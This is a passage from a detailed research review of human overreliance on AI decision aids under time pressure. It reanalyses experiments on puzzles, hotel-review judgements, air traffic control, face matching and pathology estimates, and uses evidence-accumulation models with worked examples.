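| Advice | Accuracy without → with clocks | Seconds per alien | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% → 59% | 63 → 41 | – |
| Before the person's answer | 74% → 72% | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
| After a first answer | 75% → 75% | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
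| Mixed | 70% → 65% | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |

Overreliance on early advice rose by only 5 points (p = .13). When Swaroop and colleagues analysed each shift separately, they found that people who began without clocks worked differently in their later shift without clocks. By then they had worked a timed shift, and they kept much the same pace and behaviour once the clocks were gone.

Comparing the two experiments suggests that working under time pressure changed how people behaved without it. This would hide much of the effect of time pressure in any experiment that puts the same people under both conditions. With early advice and a clock, people behaved almost identically in both experiments, taking about 40 seconds per alien and accepting 56% to 59% of the bad advice. Without a clock, people who also worked timed shifts took 48 seconds and accepted 51%, while people who never saw a clock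 took 76 seconds and accepted 41%.

Practice may explain some of the change, because people get faster at logic puzzles as they do more of them. None of the 159 people worked four shifts without clocks, so the experiment can't separate practice from the lasting effect of pressure. Shorter shifts may also have felt more hurried than one long block.

Rice and colleagues' students kept complying with a 95% reliable aid after their deadline ended, and they may have learned that complying usually worked. That explanation is less convincing for the alien puzzles, where the AI gave bad advice 40% of the time and people got no feedback on their answers after practice. Those people are more likely to have carried over a fast way of working than a well-founded opinion of the AI.

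Some people also consistently overrelied more than others. In the 20-minute experiment, people in the more overreliant half during the first ten minutes tended to be in that half during the last ten, both with and without clocks. In the experiment with four shifts, behaviour in the first shift predicted behaviour in the other three only if the first shift had clocks. This difference is only suggestive because the groups compared had 59 and 41 people.

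In an exploratory analysis of participants under time pressure in the mixed condition, the more overreliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles when advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The less overreliant half scored about the same either way and worked faster when advice came first. Designers might therefore delay advice only for people who tend to overrely on it.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

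As with the vehicle aid, people who accept more wrong advice aren't necessarily relying on the AI more. Heavier reliance should also raise acceptance of correct advice, while poorer judgement should lower it, so researchers have to report results for both trials with correct advice and trials with wrong advice.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. They judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid 50 cents for a correct answer. A second rule also took away 80 cents for a wrong one, and a third paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Some people saw no explanation of the verdict, some saw the words that influenced the AI, and some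 saw a short justification written by ChatGPT in January 2025. ChatGPT was given the AI's verdict and wrote a justification for it whether or not it was correct.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right, and how often they kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong. Under the time limit, both rates fell significantly with the written justifications, and both also fell with the highlighted words. Poorer judgement fits both declines better than Haduong and Smith's explanation, heavier reliance on the AI, which would have led people to accept more right advice. A few people did just follow the AI, including one who wrote that in the timed cases they "ended up relying on the AI's decision".

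People had little basis for judging the reviews and were right on only about 52% of them before they saw the advice. The AI, a simple text classifier, was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Following it therefore neither helped nor hurt on average, so final accuracy doesn't measure how much people relied on it. The two rates are also noisy, because each person contributed only about two relevant reviews to each rate under each payment rule. The published accuracy figures may be unreliable too, because the appendix gives identical figures for all three explanation groups, while the text reports that people with written justifications were significantly more accurate.

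The time limit was mild, since people took about 30 seconds per review even without it. With it, they hurried more than they needed to and finished in 20. The threat of losing money instead made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Yet those given written justifications still kept fewer of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, so spending longer on a decision evidently doesn't guarantee that people will resist a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

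Salatino and colleagues don't report how often the cadets and officers in their drone-strike experiment followed correct and incorrect recommendations. In the morally difficult scenarios, it's unclear what an incorrect recommendation would be, because attacking put civilians in danger and holding back put allied troops in danger.

Responsibility ratings in those scenarios fell from 73.8 when participants had 15 seconds to 70.3 when they had 4. Salatino and colleagues link the lower ratings to overreliance. But the overall drop they report is averaged over trials with and without the AI, so people may feel less responsible for any rushed decision, whether or not a machine advised them.

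In *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024), 30 clinicians in the United States received recommendations from a language model while deciding which scans to order. Sixteen had to average no more than a minute per question, and the other 14 had no time limit. The recommendations increased agreement with the model in both groups but didn't change the rate of false positives or false negatives in either. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a large difference between the groups.

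A much larger study found no increase in how often people followed the AI's answers under a time limit. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. About half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no limit. The result covers only puzzles for which people opened the chat.

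| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

People under time pressure didn't consult the chatbot more or follow its advice more. The drop in following advice looks larger for right advice than for wrong advice, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .10).

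As with the strike-planning tool, people had to open the chatbot themselves, then ask a question and read the reply within the 30 seconds. Shaw and Nave also scored unanswered puzzles as wrong, so people who read the right answer but didn't enter it in time may have lowered the measured rate of following correct advice.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who used it at least twice got 20.4% of puzzles right with no time limit and 12.1% with a 30-second limit. They followed wrong advice about equally often under both conditions, so the lower score probably reflects mistakes and timeouts on the puzzles where they didn't follow it, rather than greater overreliance.

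The results without a time limit are more worrying, since people still followed three quarters of the wrong advice they consulted. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Payment and feedback were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which helped. But people learned from the feedback when an answer was wrong, which they could not have learned from extra time alone.

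## Models of how advice enters a hurried decision, 2021 to 2025

Someone who agrees with an aid after half a second has probably reached that decision differently from someone who agrees after four seconds, but counting agreements does not capture the difference. Evidence accumulation models use response times as well as answers to infer how people reach a decision. Psychologists developed them for simple laboratory choices, and since 2021 a few have fitted them to decisions that people make with an aid. In these models, a person might follow advice for several reasons, only some of which imply that haste increases agreement.

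### How evidence turns into an answer

The models assume that a person gradually collects evidence and answers once the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. The diffusion model has a single running total that starts between two thresholds, one for each answer. Evidence for one answer moves the total towards that answer's threshold and away from the other. The total fluctuates because the evidence is noisy, but on average it drifts towards the correct answer. In the linear ballistic accumulator, each answer has its own total, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches its threshold first.

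Lowering the threshold makes answers faster but less accurate, because the noise has less time to cancel out, so modellers usually represent time pressure as a lower threshold. In *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments on air traffic control, ship surveillance and medical images, among other tasks. In every reviewed study that increased time pressure, whether through a deadline, a faster stream of items or an instruction to hurry, people lowered their thresholds.

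Deadlines can also change how fast evidence builds up. When people had less time to classify ships, their evidence totals rose faster, but the gap between the rates for right and wrong answers narrowed, meaning that they worked harder but told the ships apart less well. In air traffic tasks, Boag and colleagues also found that haste makes people lean towards answering "conflict" (that two aircraft will come too close). Even if people ignored an aid, this tendency would make them agree with it more often when it warns of a conflict and less often when it reports none.

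### A head start for the advised answer

In a diffusion model, advice can move the starting point of the evidence total closer to the advised answer's threshold, so the person needs less evidence to agree than to disagree. The anchoring that Rastogi and colleagues described would appear in the model as this shift.

Let the thresholds be a distance a apart, and let advice shift the starting point by d from the middle. If the image gives no evidence either way, the total wanders at random until it hits a threshold, and

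P(advised answer) = 0.5 + d/a

With a starting-point shift of d = 0.3 and a separation of a = 2, the person chooses the advised answer 65% of the time. If time pressure halves the separation to a = 1, they choose it 80% of the time. The advice shifts the starting point by the same amount, but the person now needs less evidence to reach an answer. If the shift shrinks in proportion to the separation, to 0.15, agreement stays at 65% despite the deadline.

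Most images do give some evidence. Let v be the average drift towards the advised answer, negative when the advice is wrong, and set the noise to 1. Then

P(advised answer) = [1 − exp(−2v(a/2 + d))] / [1 − exp(−2va)]

The next table uses a drift of 1 towards the correct answer. (All the numbers in these examples are invented.)

| Threshold separation | Shift | Accuracy without advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
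|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 88% | 94% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 73% | 92% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 73% | 84% | 42% |

If the shift stays the same, haste hardly affects how often the person accepts correct advice but nearly triples how often they accept wrong advice. Even the proportional shift no longer cancels the effect of haste, because the person now makes more mistakes of their own.

Whether this helps overall depends on the aid and on how hard the images are. Here is the person's accuracy with an unchanged shift of 0.3 and two aids of different reliability:

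| Drift towards the correct answer | Threshold separation | No aid | 95% reliable aid | 65% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easier images) | 2 | 88.1% | 93.4% | 88.2% |
| 1 (easier images) | 1 | 73.1% | 89.6% | 73.3% |
| 0.5 (harder images) | 2 | 73.1% | 82.8% | 75.1% |
| 0.5 (harder images) | 1 | 62.2% | 84.2% | 66.7% |

On the harder images, haste raises accuracy slightly with the good aid and lowers it a lot with the poor one, which is the pattern Rice and colleagues reported. On the easier images, it lowers accuracy with both. A head start that stays the same while the threshold drops can therefore produce the New Mexico benefit and also make it vanish when targets are easy. If the head start instead shrinks to 0.15, haste lowers accuracy on the harder images with the good aid from 82.8% to 74.2%. The two laboratories' results could therefore differ because of a quantity that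 neither measured, though this does not show that Rice's students had a fixed head start.

A fixed shift is also what a sensible person would use. For an aid that is right with probability r, the ideal is

d = ln[r / (1 − r)] / (2v)

and a doesn't appear in it. With v = 1, the ideal shift for a 65% reliable aid is 0.31. For a 95% reliable aid it is 1.47, which lies beyond the threshold even at a = 2, where the threshold is only 1 away from the middle. A person who normally answers once they are 88% sure has no reason to look at the image if the aid is right 95% of the time. Following advice more when in a hurry can therefore be a consequence of accepting less certainty, with no loss of vigilance towards the aid in particular.

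In a judgement-first design, a person's own first answer probably has a head start over the advice. People with little time to revise should therefore stick to that answer, as Cao and colleagues found.

### Advice that slows down disagreement

Advice may instead change how fast the evidence builds up. If it adds a constant drift of 0.31 towards the advised answer and leaves the starting point in the middle, a person shown an image with no evidence again agrees 65% of the time at a = 2, but only 58% at a = 1. If so, advice should influence people less when they hurry, because they answer before the small drift has had time to add up.

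In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues measured such changes in the rate of accumulation. Their 24 participants watched pairs of aircraft fly towards an intersection and judged whether the two would come within five nautical miles of each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions over two days, half with an aid that displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" next to each aircraft. The aid was right 90% of the time, so each person received 120 wrong recommendations, far more than in most experiments on aids.

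| | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy on matched trials without aid | Time for correct answers with aid | Time without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Weighting the two rows by how often the aid was right gives an accuracy of about 92%, two points above the aid alone. These participants therefore outperformed the aid, which participants in Berlin mostly failed to do. They accepted 27% of the wrong advice, but would have got 11% of those trials wrong without the aid.

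Strickland and colleagues distinguish two ways advice can change how fast evidence accumulates for each answer. Excitation speeds up accumulation for the advised answer, and inhibition slows it down for the other one. The response times suggest inhibition, because correct advice did not make participants faster, as excitation would have. Suppose each answer needs 6 units of evidence and the correct one gains 3 per second, so it takes 2 seconds. If wrong advice inhibits the correct answer to 2.4 units per second, that answer takes 2.5 seconds. Correct advice inhibits only the incorrect answer, which prevents some errors but doesn't make the correct answer any faster.

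The fitted model was consistent with this. Inhibition was strong, excitation was weak, and the aid hardly changed the thresholds. Inhibition is attractive as a safeguard because it can't produce an answer by itself, so the person still has to get evidence for the advised answer from the aircraft.

A reviewer suggested that people might take in the advice before looking at the aircraft, which would give the advised answer a head start. Strickland and colleagues fitted a version of the model that allowed for this and found no support for the suggestion. Their result counts against the explanation in the previous examples, at least for this task.

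The payment scheme may have contributed to this result. Accepting a wrong recommendation cost nine times as much as rejecting a right one. In a block of 600 trials, someone who always copied the aid would have gained 540 points and lost 540, and so earned no bonus. Participants didn't know the exact weights, but the instructions warned them that accepting wrong advice would cost substantially more. The aid might well have more influence on people who receive no such warning.

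The study used a single deadline of 8 seconds. People took about 2 seconds to answer and failed to answer on only 0.17% of trials, so the limit put them under little pressure. Strickland and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an imperfect aid may be undesirable under high time pressure because its errors slow people down. In these data, correctly overruling the aid took 0.4 seconds longer than correctly agreeing with it. A deadline of about two and a half seconds would therefore cut off a larger share of correct overrulings than of correct agreements, unless people lowered their thresholds enough to finish in time. If the experimenter then scored late answers as agreement, as the software in Liu and colleagues' drone task did, overreliance would appear to rise even though nobody trusted the aid more than before.

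### When the aid triggers the answer

People can also answer using the advice alone. In a race model, this happens when excitation from the advice is strong enough to bring the advised answer to its threshold without any evidence from the image. Blind following, as in the earlier arithmetic, is the simplest version.

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, compared aids that were 75% and 95% reliable in an air traffic task. People treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser, but with the 95% aid they also accumulated evidence directly from its advice. The 95% aid had larger effects on both answers and response times, and people trusted it more. Individuals who drew more evidence directly from the advice also tended to trust the aid more. The study did not vary the response deadline.

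A later tutorial from the group, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), combines the findings into a general rule. People rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is better.

If the rule holds, excitation should begin once haste makes people less accurate than the aid, so a deadline could change how they use an aid even if the aid stays the same. But they would have to notice that they had become less accurate. In the Berlin luggage experiment of 2021, the hurried group rated their aid as less reliable than the unhurried group did, which doesn't suggest that people readily think better of an aid when they are struggling.

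A lower threshold has a similar effect even if people notice nothing. Excitation too weak to reach a high threshold before the other evidence arrives may be enough to reach a low one. Likewise, a head start of 0.3 reaches the threshold when the separation between thresholds falls to 0.6, and at that separation or less, the person copies the aid. Time pressure, as well as trust, may therefore affect whether people weigh the aid's advice with other evidence or respond to it immediately.

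### A thesis that varied the time

The most direct test comes from *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (Van Rossum, 2025), in which 74 people judged patterns that resembled QR codes. Everyone received both 60% and 80% accurate advice, and worked both with sufficient time and under time pressure. Some people had advice from an AI and others from a human expert.

A diffusion model placed the effect of advice mainly in the starting point, which shifted further towards the advised answer for the more accurate advice and under time pressure. The larger shift under time pressure doesn't by itself mean that people gave the advice more weight. Modellers usually express the starting point as a share of the threshold separation, a, so the same shift counts as larger when the thresholds are closer together. In the worked example, a fixed shift of 0.3 puts the starting point 0.65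 of the way to the advised answer at a = 2 and 0.80 of the way at a = 1.

The results are less consistent when separated by type of adviser. With human advice, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was 80% accurate. With AI advice, time pressure did not increase reliance on the 80% accurate source. People with enough time tended to disagree with the 60% accurate AI, and time pressure reduced that tendency.

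A head start of fixed size can't explain this last result. If the shift is −0.1, so that the total starts nearer the answer the AI advised against, a person with no other evidence agrees 45% of the time at a = 2 and 40% at a = 1, so haste should have made the aversion stronger. A proportional shift would have left it unchanged. People must have altered the shift, perhaps because opposing a source takes some deliberate effort that they couldn't spare. Haste helped them here, since even advice that is 60% accurate is better than guessing.

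This is one experiment by one student. Its key finding depends on a combination of adviser, accuracy and time, and each adviser had only about 37 participants if the groups were equal. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it isn't enough to settle whether haste makes people rely on machines.

It is also hard to reconcile with other work from Utrecht. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, ran two experiments in which 46 people each agreed or disagreed with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. Messages urged people to respond faster, but the study didn't compare different amounts of time pressure. People took longer to respond to AI advice than to human advice, by 90 milliseconds in one experiment and 47 in the other. In the model, this delay came from higher thresholds, meaning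 more caution, and not from a different starting point.

Van Maanen and colleagues also report a general preference for agreeing, which would support the head-start account, but their estimates leave this uncertain. In the first experiment, the distance to the threshold was 2.58 for agreeing and 4.43 for disagreeing when human advice was wrong, but 3.51 and 3.68 when it was right. In the second, when human advice was right, the distance was longer for agreeing (4.18) than for disagreeing (3.13). A head start exists before the person has examined the X-ray, so it can't depend on whether the advice is right. Some of the estimated head start probably came from the X-rays themselves.

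### Telling the accounts apart

Images that contain no evidence would separate the accounts most cleanly, because any agreement above 50% then comes from the advice. The simple diffusion model makes these predictions for a shorter deadline, assuming that the deadline does nothing except lower the threshold:

| How the advice acts | Agreement on images without evidence | Fast and slow answers |
|---|---|---|
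| Head start of fixed size | Rises | Fast answers agree more |
| Head start proportional to the separation | Stays the same | Fast answers agree more |
| Constant push on the rate | Falls | Both agree equally often |
| Copying on some share of trials | Rises only if people copy more often | Depends on when people copy |

Comparing fast and slow answers is useful because it can be done within a single deadline. An early lead matters most when the person answers almost at once and its effect gradually fades with noise, while a push on the rate acts throughout the decision. Copying is harder to identify because its timing can vary. If people copy without looking at the image, their agreements with the aid should cluster among the very fast answers. If they search first and turn to the aid when time is nearly up, the agreements should cluster just before the deadline. In both cases, the copied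 answers are right exactly as often as the aid is, however clear the image.

The experimenter would also have to test people without the aid under each deadline, since time pressure changes the rates as well as the thresholds. Late answers need their own category, because counting them as "absent" or as agreement would remove the slow decisions the comparison depends on.

The hardest requirement to meet is the number of trials. With a 95% reliable aid, each of Strickland and colleagues' 24 participants would have seen 60 wrong recommendations in the same 1,200 aided decisions. Dividing these between two deadlines would leave 30 for each, to be split again between missed conflicts and false warnings. Rice reported the benefit of haste with this kind of aid, which gives a modeller the fewest errors to work with.

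## Face matching and tumour-cell estimates, 2024 to 2026

Two experiments, unlike most of the detection studies, recorded people's own answers before showing them the advice. Hua and colleagues asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in an image.

The two groups interpret the earlier work from Berlin differently. Hua and colleagues take the letter-search experiments as evidence that time pressure increases reliance in the broad sense. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites the luggage experiments of 2020 as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance.

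### Faces that disappear after 2, 5 or 10 seconds

The 129 participants in the face experiment, all living in the United States, judged 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces online. Half the pairs showed one person twice, and the rest showed two different people. The faces stayed on the screen for 2 seconds in one block of 26 pairs, 5 seconds in another and 10 seconds in a third. After the faces disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and rated the answer as a guess, probable or definite. They then saw their answer next to a facial recognition system's decision and gave a final answer.

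A real neural network had classified all 78 pairs correctly. To create errors for participants to catch, Hua and colleagues reversed its decision on one "same" pair and one "different" pair in each block, choosing pairs that the network had only narrowly classified correctly. The simulated system was right on 24 of the 26 pairs in every block, or 92.3%, and they told participants this in the instructions.

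The experiment limited how long people could view the faces but set no deadline for either answer. By the time they saw the advice, they could no longer check it against the faces. Someone who had answered "same" and then read "different" could only weigh their memory of the faces against the system's stated accuracy. A passport officer who receives conflicting advice can look at the traveller again, even with a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

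Two seconds is also a fairly mild limit for face matching. Hua and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people matched faces about as well with 2 seconds as with unlimited time, but were about 60% correct with a fifth of a second.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Trials on which the decision changed | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
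| First answer contradicted the system (estimate) | 36% | 33% | 32% |
| Switches per disagreement (estimate) | 50% | 51% | 46% |

(The first row follows from the final accuracy and the published average of first and final accuracy for each limit. The next few paragraphs explain the two estimates.)

The improvement from first to final answer was significantly larger with a 2-second limit than with a 10-second limit. Final accuracy stayed well below the system's 92.3% under every time limit, as in the Berlin experiments.

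### More disagreements or more willingness to switch

People changed their decision significantly more often after seeing the faces for 2 seconds than for 10, and the paper's title accordingly states that time pressure increases reliance. But their first answers were also worse at 2 seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often and, as Hua and colleagues note, had more opportunity to switch. The switch fraction, the number of switches per disagreement, shows whether they were also more willing to switch.

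The published figures are enough for a rough estimate. Nearly all the changes (about 1,651 out of 1,660) were towards the system's answer, so it's safe to treat every change as a switch to that answer. The estimate also needs people's first accuracy on the pairs that the system got wrong. Accuracy on those pairs fell from first to final answer by 44.4% of its starting level at 2 seconds, 45.3% at 5 and 31.1% at 10, and people switched to wrong advice 138 times. These figures imply that people's first answers were right on about 40%, 43% and 50% of those pairs, respectively. The pairs that were close calls for the network were evidently hard for people too.

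In a 2-second block, the average person got 9.7 of the 26 first answers wrong. The system gave the same wrong answer on about 1.2 of these and the right answer on the other 8.5. It also wrongly contradicted 0.8 correct answers, making 9.3 disagreements in total. The same calculation gives 8.4 disagreements in a 10-second block. People switched answers 4.61 times per block at 2 seconds and 3.85 times at 10, or in about 50% and 46% of disagreements.

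If people had switched as often per disagreement at 2 seconds as at 10 seconds, the extra disagreements would still have produced about half of the rise in changed answers. The other half may reflect a greater willingness to switch, by about four percentage points. The standard error of that difference is at least two points, so the true increase could be anywhere from zero to about eight points. The estimate also depends heavily on the few pairs that the system got wrong. If people's first answers on those pairs were equally accurate under all three time limits, greater willingness could account for only about a quarter of the rise. The data are public, so other researchers can replace this estimate with an exact count.

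The larger improvement at 2 seconds is even weaker evidence that people were more willing to follow the aid. Final answers were more accurate than first answers by 14.8 points at 2 seconds and 12.2 points at 10. If people had switched at the same rates at 2 seconds as in the 10-second blocks, they would still have gained about 14.4 points, because they had more wrong answers to correct. As in the Berlin experiments, a constant willingness to follow the aid can also explain why the shorter deadline lowered final accuracy by only 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 points for first accuracy.

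Confidence affected switching much more than viewing time did. When the system correctly contradicted their first answer, people switched about 70% of the time if that answer was a guess, 46% if they had called it probable and 28% if they had called it definite. These rates assume that people were equally accurate on the system's error pairs at every level of confidence. It is reasonable to switch more often when unsure, but these participants weren't good at judging when they were right. Only 74% of their "definite" first answers were correct, so even then they would have done better to follow a system that was 92.3% accurate.

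Hua and colleagues found that participants' confidence was similar under all three viewing limits. Those who saw the faces for only 2 seconds were less accurate but not much less confident, which may be why their willingness to switch rose so little.

### When the system was wrong

Hua and colleagues expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors. Accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong fell after people saw its advice, but the fall was not significantly larger at 2 seconds than at 10 (p = .29). They suggest that the null result may be due to each person seeing only two errors per viewing limit. Adding many more errors would have meant lengthening the task or making the system less accurate than modern ones.

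Unequal opportunity also affects this test, but in the other direction. Wrong advice can mislead only people who first have the right answer, and hurried people had fewer right answers to give up. Across all error trials, accuracy fell by about 18 points at 2 seconds and 16 points at 10, a small difference. But as a share of the right answers people could have abandoned, the loss was 44% at 2 seconds and 31% at 10.

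That gap is about two standard errors wide if every answer is treated as independent. It suggests that people who had seen less of the faces were more easily persuaded to give up a correct answer, though the 5-second figure of 45% does not fit a steady increase with time pressure. The evidence is weak because the 2-second and 10-second figures are based on only about 46 and 40 switches.

A border agency might care more about the officer's final answer than about how the officer reached it. By the same estimates, people's final answers repeated the system's error on about 78% of error trials with a 2-second deadline and 65% with a 10-second deadline. Most of the increase at the shorter deadline comes from first answers that were already wrong. If the system passes an impostor whom the officer had already independently accepted, the impostor gets through even though the officer didn't defer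 to the system.

### An earlier experiment with easier faces

Before this experiment, Hua and colleagues ran a preregistered one with the same aim and a large sample, using the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2, a standard set of face pairs. The results went in the expected direction but weren't statistically significant. The first answers were more accurate than expected, so they suspected a ceiling effect and switched to harder pairs for the experiment they published in full.

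Hua's honours thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), describes an experiment of this kind with 56 psychology students. It may not be the same one, since 56 is not a large sample. The students saw pairs from the Glasgow test for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and the system was again 92.3% accurate. They changed their decisions on 8.2%, 6.7% and 7.1% of trials, with no significant difference between the time limits.

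The students' first answers were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% in the later experiment. A system this accurate would have disagreed with them on between 14% and 21% of trials, depending on how often they were right on the pairs it got wrong. In the later experiment, the system disagreed with people on about 34% of trials. So the students had roughly half as many opportunities to switch and switched about half as often. They may have been about as willing to switch when the system disagreed with them, and with so few disagreements, a small effect of viewing time on that willingness would have been very hard to detect.

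In the thesis, the students were less accurate under shorter viewing limits when the photographs showed two different people, but not when they showed the same person. Catching impostors depends on accuracy with pairs of different people, and averaging over both kinds of pair partly hides the loss.

In the thesis, Hua also tested whether asking for a first answer changes how people use the system. In an experiment without time limits, 74 people gave a first answer before seeing the system's decision. Hua compared them with 74 people from an earlier study who had seen the decision straight away. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. When the system was wrong, those who had answered first were right 64.5% of the time and the others 68.2%, so answering first did not appear to help people resist wrong advice. The groups came from separate studies rather than from random assignment,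 so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

In the face experiment, participants could only keep their answer or switch it. Rosbach and colleagues studied estimates from 0 to 100%, which people can also move part of the way towards the advice. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of a pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this percentage because genetic tests work only on samples that contain enough tumour DNA. Pathologists normally estimate the percentage at a glance because counting every cell would take too long.

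The experts first assessed all 20 images alone. At least two weeks later they saw the same images again with an AI's estimate, its markings of individual cells, and examples of cells it classed as tumour and non-tumour. The AI was a real cell detector that worked very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), half the images in each round had a 10-second timer. The screen blurred both the image and the AI's advice after 7.5 seconds, but it still accepted answers after the timer ran out. The time limit was fairly severe, since the researchers had calculated that entering an estimate would itself take about seven seconds.

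*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results. The three papers analyse the same 560 aided estimates, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond that of a single paper.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
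| Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The experts made smaller errors with the AI than alone (p < .01). The timer made their unaided estimates worse, but this effect was barely significant on a one-sided test. It had no significant effect on their aided estimates. The aided round always came second, so some of the improvement with the AI could come from having seen the images before.

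### Measuring the weight of advice

Researchers on advice-taking usually measure how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice. If I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

An expert who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Someone who moves away from the advice, to 20%, has a weight of −0.5. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. If they are one point apart and the person moves by five, the weight is 5 or −5, depending on the direction.

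Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The index gives the same result as the ordinary formula for final estimates between I and A, but it differs when the person moves away from the advice. The expert who drops from 30% to 20% after seeing an AI estimate of 50% has a weight of 0.25 instead of −0.5. The index therefore counts a move away from the advice as partial acceptance, a weakness that Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge.

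By this measure, the experts gave more weight to the AI when the timer was running (p = .017). The two earlier papers have slightly higher figures, 0.49 and 0.55. The 2026 paper leaves out the cases where the index is undefined, which may account for the difference.

### What two weeks do to the measure

In the face-matching experiment, people saw the advice seconds after their first answer, with that answer still in front of them, so any change is almost certainly a response to the advice. The pathologists made a fresh estimate after two weeks or more. They would probably have given a somewhat different number on a second look even without AI, and the formula counts that difference as an effect of the advice too.

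Such random differences cancel out on average in the ordinary formula, because they go away from the advice as often as towards it, but they don't cancel in the version that Rosbach and colleagues used, which never goes below zero. The next table applies that version to an imaginary expert who ignores the AI. The AI's estimate is 15 points from the expert's first estimate, which was the median distance in part of the pathology data. The expert's second estimate differs from the first by the amount shown, towards the AI's estimate half the time and away from it the other half.

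| Difference between the two estimates | Weight if it moves towards the AI | Weight if it moves away | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 10 points | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 12 points | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

An expert who never looked at the AI's advice would show almost exactly the published rise from 0.48 to 0.54 if their estimates varied by 10 points without the timer and 12 points with it. The timer made unaided estimates less accurate, so it probably made them less repeatable too. The real experts may still have used the advice, but nobody measured how much their estimates varied from one round to the next, so it's unclear how much of the 0.48, or of the rise, reflects the advice.

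It also makes comparisons with other research doubtful. Rosbach and colleagues point out that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while their experts moved 51% on average. The 30% figure comes mostly from studies in which people revise an estimate they have just made.

The 2026 paper also uses a regression to predict the expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Without the timer, the first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. With the timer, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The regression accounts for the direction of each change, but the two-week gap distorts its results too. The first estimate is an imprecise record of how the expert sees the image, and the AI's estimate contains information about the same image. The AI's estimate therefore helps predict the final one even if the expert never reads the AI's.

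Some invented numbers illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose an expert's true impression varies between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's estimates differ from that impression by 15 points, and each of the expert's own estimates differs from it by 10. A regression then gives the AI a weight of 0.28 even though the expert ignores it. If a timer raises that last figure from 10 points to 12, the AI's weight rises to 0.34, which is nearly as large an increase as the one in the pathology data.

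The finding that experienced pathologists relied less on the AI calls for similar caution. The index fell by 0.06 with each step up the four categories of experience, so it was 0.18 lower in the most experienced group than in the least experienced, three times the effect of the timer. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that experienced pathologists trust their own judgement more. These pathologists may also be more consistent from one round to the next, which would lower the index too.

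A third round without the AI, again with and without the timer, would solve most of these problems. The researchers could measure how much estimates change without the AI and subtract that from the change with it.

### One change under two names

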